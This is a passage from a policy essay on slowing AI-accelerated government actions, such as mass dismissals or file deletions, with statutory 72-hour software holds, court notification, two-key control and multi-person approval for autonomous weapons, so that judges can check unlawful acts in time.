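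$$1 + 12 + 24 + 1 = 38 \text{ hours}.$$

This would easily stop a closure that took six days, but it would be much too slow for one that took an hour.

The judge could save more time by letting AI write her ruling and signing it with little thought, but she would be as weak a check as the official who approves 200 cases a day. She would do better to hear the main arguments before the act begins, as Judge Chutkan did with the Washington arch. An AI system could also warn her that an act was starting, though the government might produce filings as fast as she could read summaries of them.

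Any remaining gap has to be closed by slowing the act down. Suppose a statute required the government's software to hold any mass dismissal or deletion of files for 72 hours and to notify the court at once. The judge's order would arrive 34 hours before the hold ended. A government closing the office lawfully would be delayed by three days. With the original lag of 9 days, the hold would have to last more than three times as long, so faster checks make a built-in delay easier to accept.

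The hold works only if the president cannot switch it off. If his appointees run the software, it protects the office no better than Germany's automatic suspension protected *Compact*. A court or a legislative agency could hold a second key, so neither side could lift the delay alone. Forethought proposes a similar safeguard for large groups of autonomous weapons. Several people would have to approve an order before it took effect, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

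A delay that protects against a coup could be disastrous during a missile attack, when commanders may have only minutes to respond. Air defenses would need an exemption, and a leader might try to stretch it to cover domestic opponents by calling them foreign agents. Dismissals, payments and record deletions almost never have to happen within the hour, so a built-in delay suits them much better.
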